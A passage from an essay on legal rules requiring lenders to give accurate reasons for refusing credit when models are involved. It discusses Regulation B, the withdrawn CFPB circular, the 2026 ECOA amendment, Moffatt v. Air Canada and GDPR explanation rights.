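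But the letter doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is acceptable instead of "too short a period of residence", so a lender could presumably write only "income". This explains much less than the doctors and policy researchers interviewed in 2022 had in mind. The CFPB also thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Lenders that use scoring systems have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. One method the CFPB accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, a comparison similar to the one SHAP makes. For application 214, the imaginary case used earlier to compare explanation methods, this method would put income first, whereas TalkToModel would put the loan amount first. The choice of method matters most if the letter gives only one or two reasons.

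The regulation treats human decisions the same way, roughly as Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended for AI in general. If an officer refuses an application after the model has passed it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. A language model that refuses an application doesn't fit neatly into the category of human decisions or that of scoring systems, because it isn't a person and may not score separate factors. In either case, the lender must report the actual reasons for the refusal.

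Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit. Under its rules on these forms, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender can't tick the closest reason if it isn't the one the lender used. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Sending an applicant a language model's stock reason for refusing loans would raise much the same problem, since it may not be the reason the lender used.

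### Guidance that no longer applies

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) explained how these rules apply to complex algorithms. A lender couldn't use an algorithm that prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it couldn't claim as a defense that it didn't understand its own system. A footnote covered methods that explain a model after the fact, which would include LIME and SHAP. Because these only approximate the model, the lender had to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which the CFPB said might be impossible for some models.

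The agency withdrew this circular and a 2023 circular about the sample forms in May 2025, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where this would reduce the burden on businesses, and that it was cutting its own enforcement to what the law requires. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but it doesn't appear to have reinstated the circular.

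*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from the consumer law centre NCLC, counts 67 withdrawn documents and states that the notice doesn't question the content of any of them. The second claim goes slightly too far, because the notice criticises an opinion about fees for account information and claims that many of the documents went beyond the law. But it doesn't specifically object to the circular on algorithms.

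Withdrawing the circular changed neither the Act nor the regulation. Lenders still have to give the actual reasons, and a lender probably cannot do this reliably without checking its explanations. But the federal agency no longer spells this out and is less likely to pursue lenders that ignore it.

The agency has since amended the regulation. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists the main changes, which don't include the duty to give reasons. But one change affects what an applicant can do with a true reason. Previously, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend the harm. The amended regulation, which took effect in July 2026, removes that liability.

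Suppose the bank's letter truthfully gives renting as the reason, and the applicant discovers that refusing renters excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the amended regulation, the applicant would have to show that the bank deliberately used renting as a stand-in for race. The letter would still be useful, because the applicant could buy a home or apply to another bank, but it would help them less in challenging the bank than it would have before the amendment.

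### The airline and its chatbot

A business can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers, even if no law required it to tell them anything. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided one such case, a small claim, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that customers who had already travelled could get a reduced bereavement fare by applying within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, didn't allow applications after travel.

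Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The famous description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity is his paraphrase of the airline's argument.

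Rivers ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the price paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

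The case is famous but carries little legal weight. In an email to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada sent an employee to argue its side and told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so nobody tested the harder question of whether a less predictable system should be treated differently. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Still, it would be strange if a company could escape responsibility by choosing a less predictable chatbot.

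A loan applicant would find such a claim harder to win. Suppose the bank's chatbot says an application was refused because of low income. The applicant pays for a training course to get a better job, reapplies and is turned down again because they still rent. They would have to prove that the chatbot's statement was untrue. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's own page contradicted it. The loan applicant would have no comparable evidence unless the bank handed over its records or reran the application. If the applicant won, they would recover the cost of the course but would not get the loan.

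### Passing on the model's own explanation

The bank could save a lot of work by putting the model's sentence straight into the refusal letter. None of these rules forbids this as such, and a true sentence may well be enough, but the bank can't tell whether the sentence is true by reading it.

The table applies the American and European standards to four letters the bank might send, assuming the applicant's rented flat really was the main reason for the refusal.

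| What the letter contains | Regulation B | GDPR, if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| "Income too low for the amount" | Fails, because it isn't the actual reason | Fails for the same reason |
| The model's complete formula | Probably fails, because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | Fails, because the applicant can't be expected to understand it |
| "Type of housing" | Probably enough | Probably too little |
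| "You rent your home. We would have approved the same application from a homeowner." | Probably enough | Probably enough |

The first of the four letters is the easiest to read but the least useful. A formula can be accurate but is hard to read. European law requires an explanation to be both readable and accurate, while American law requires accuracy but allows an answer that is barely more than a label. A language model can help with readability, but neither law lets the bank substitute a clear sentence for the actual reason.

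An applicant could pursue the bank for inaccurate reasons even if a supplier's model invented them. Under Regulation B, a lender that sends notices through a third party isn't liable for the third party's mistakes if it provided accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent such mistakes. A bank that let its supplier's model invent the reasons wouldn't have known the actual ones, so it would have had no accurate information to provide. It might be able to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, but that would be a separate dispute.

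Leaving the duty with the bank is also practical. Unlike the applicant, the bank chose the model, has both the application and the instructions, and can run altered versions of the case. It could use the model's explanation as a draft, test it against reruns like those described earlier, and send it only if it passed. For some refusals, the tests won't produce a clear reason. The withdrawn circular would have forbidden lenders to use a model that left them without one. The regulation still requires an accurate reason, so a bank that can't find one would be safer using a simpler model or having a person decide.

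### Who does the work

The obvious objection to explanation rights is that they put the work on the person harmed. A loan applicant has to suspect that something is wrong, ask for the reasons, understand them, notice that they are false and persuade an authority or a court to act. People who need a loan urgently are unlikely to have the time or money for this, and they have less information than anyone else involved.

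Most people would have found another phone company rather than work as hard as CK did to get an explanation. More than five years after winning in court, she was still trying to get the ruling enforced, and the 2025 judgment sent the matter back to the court in Vienna.

The reply is that people can't properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The CJEU relied on this argument when it described the main purpose of the right to an explanation as enabling people to give their view of an automated decision and to challenge it. If a bank's records show an income of 4,000 when the applicant earns 40,000, the applicant is best placed to notice the error, but only if the letter explaining the decision mentions income.

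Explanation rights can also help people who never use them. The CFPB quoted American courts as saying that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. But this deterrent works only if lenders expect someone to notice a false explanation. A model that attaches a respectable-sounding reason to every refusal could weaken it, because the lender's staff might never see a reason they would be embarrassed to defend.

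The reply convincingly shows that people need reasons, but it doesn't show that they should also have to find out whether those reasons are true. A false explanation does more harm here than a missing one, because an applicant who receives no reasons at least knows that something is missing.

The law can shift some of this work to lenders and regulators. American lenders must send applicants the reasons or tell them they can ask, so people don't have to discover the right for themselves. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand any information they need from a company, including material the company wouldn't show a customer. An authority could use this power to check a bank's stated reasons without waiting for a complaint.

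In the United States, the Federal Register notice justifies the agency's reduced enforcement partly on the grounds that other federal agencies and the states have overlapping powers. If they don't take over that enforcement, more of it will fall to the applicants.
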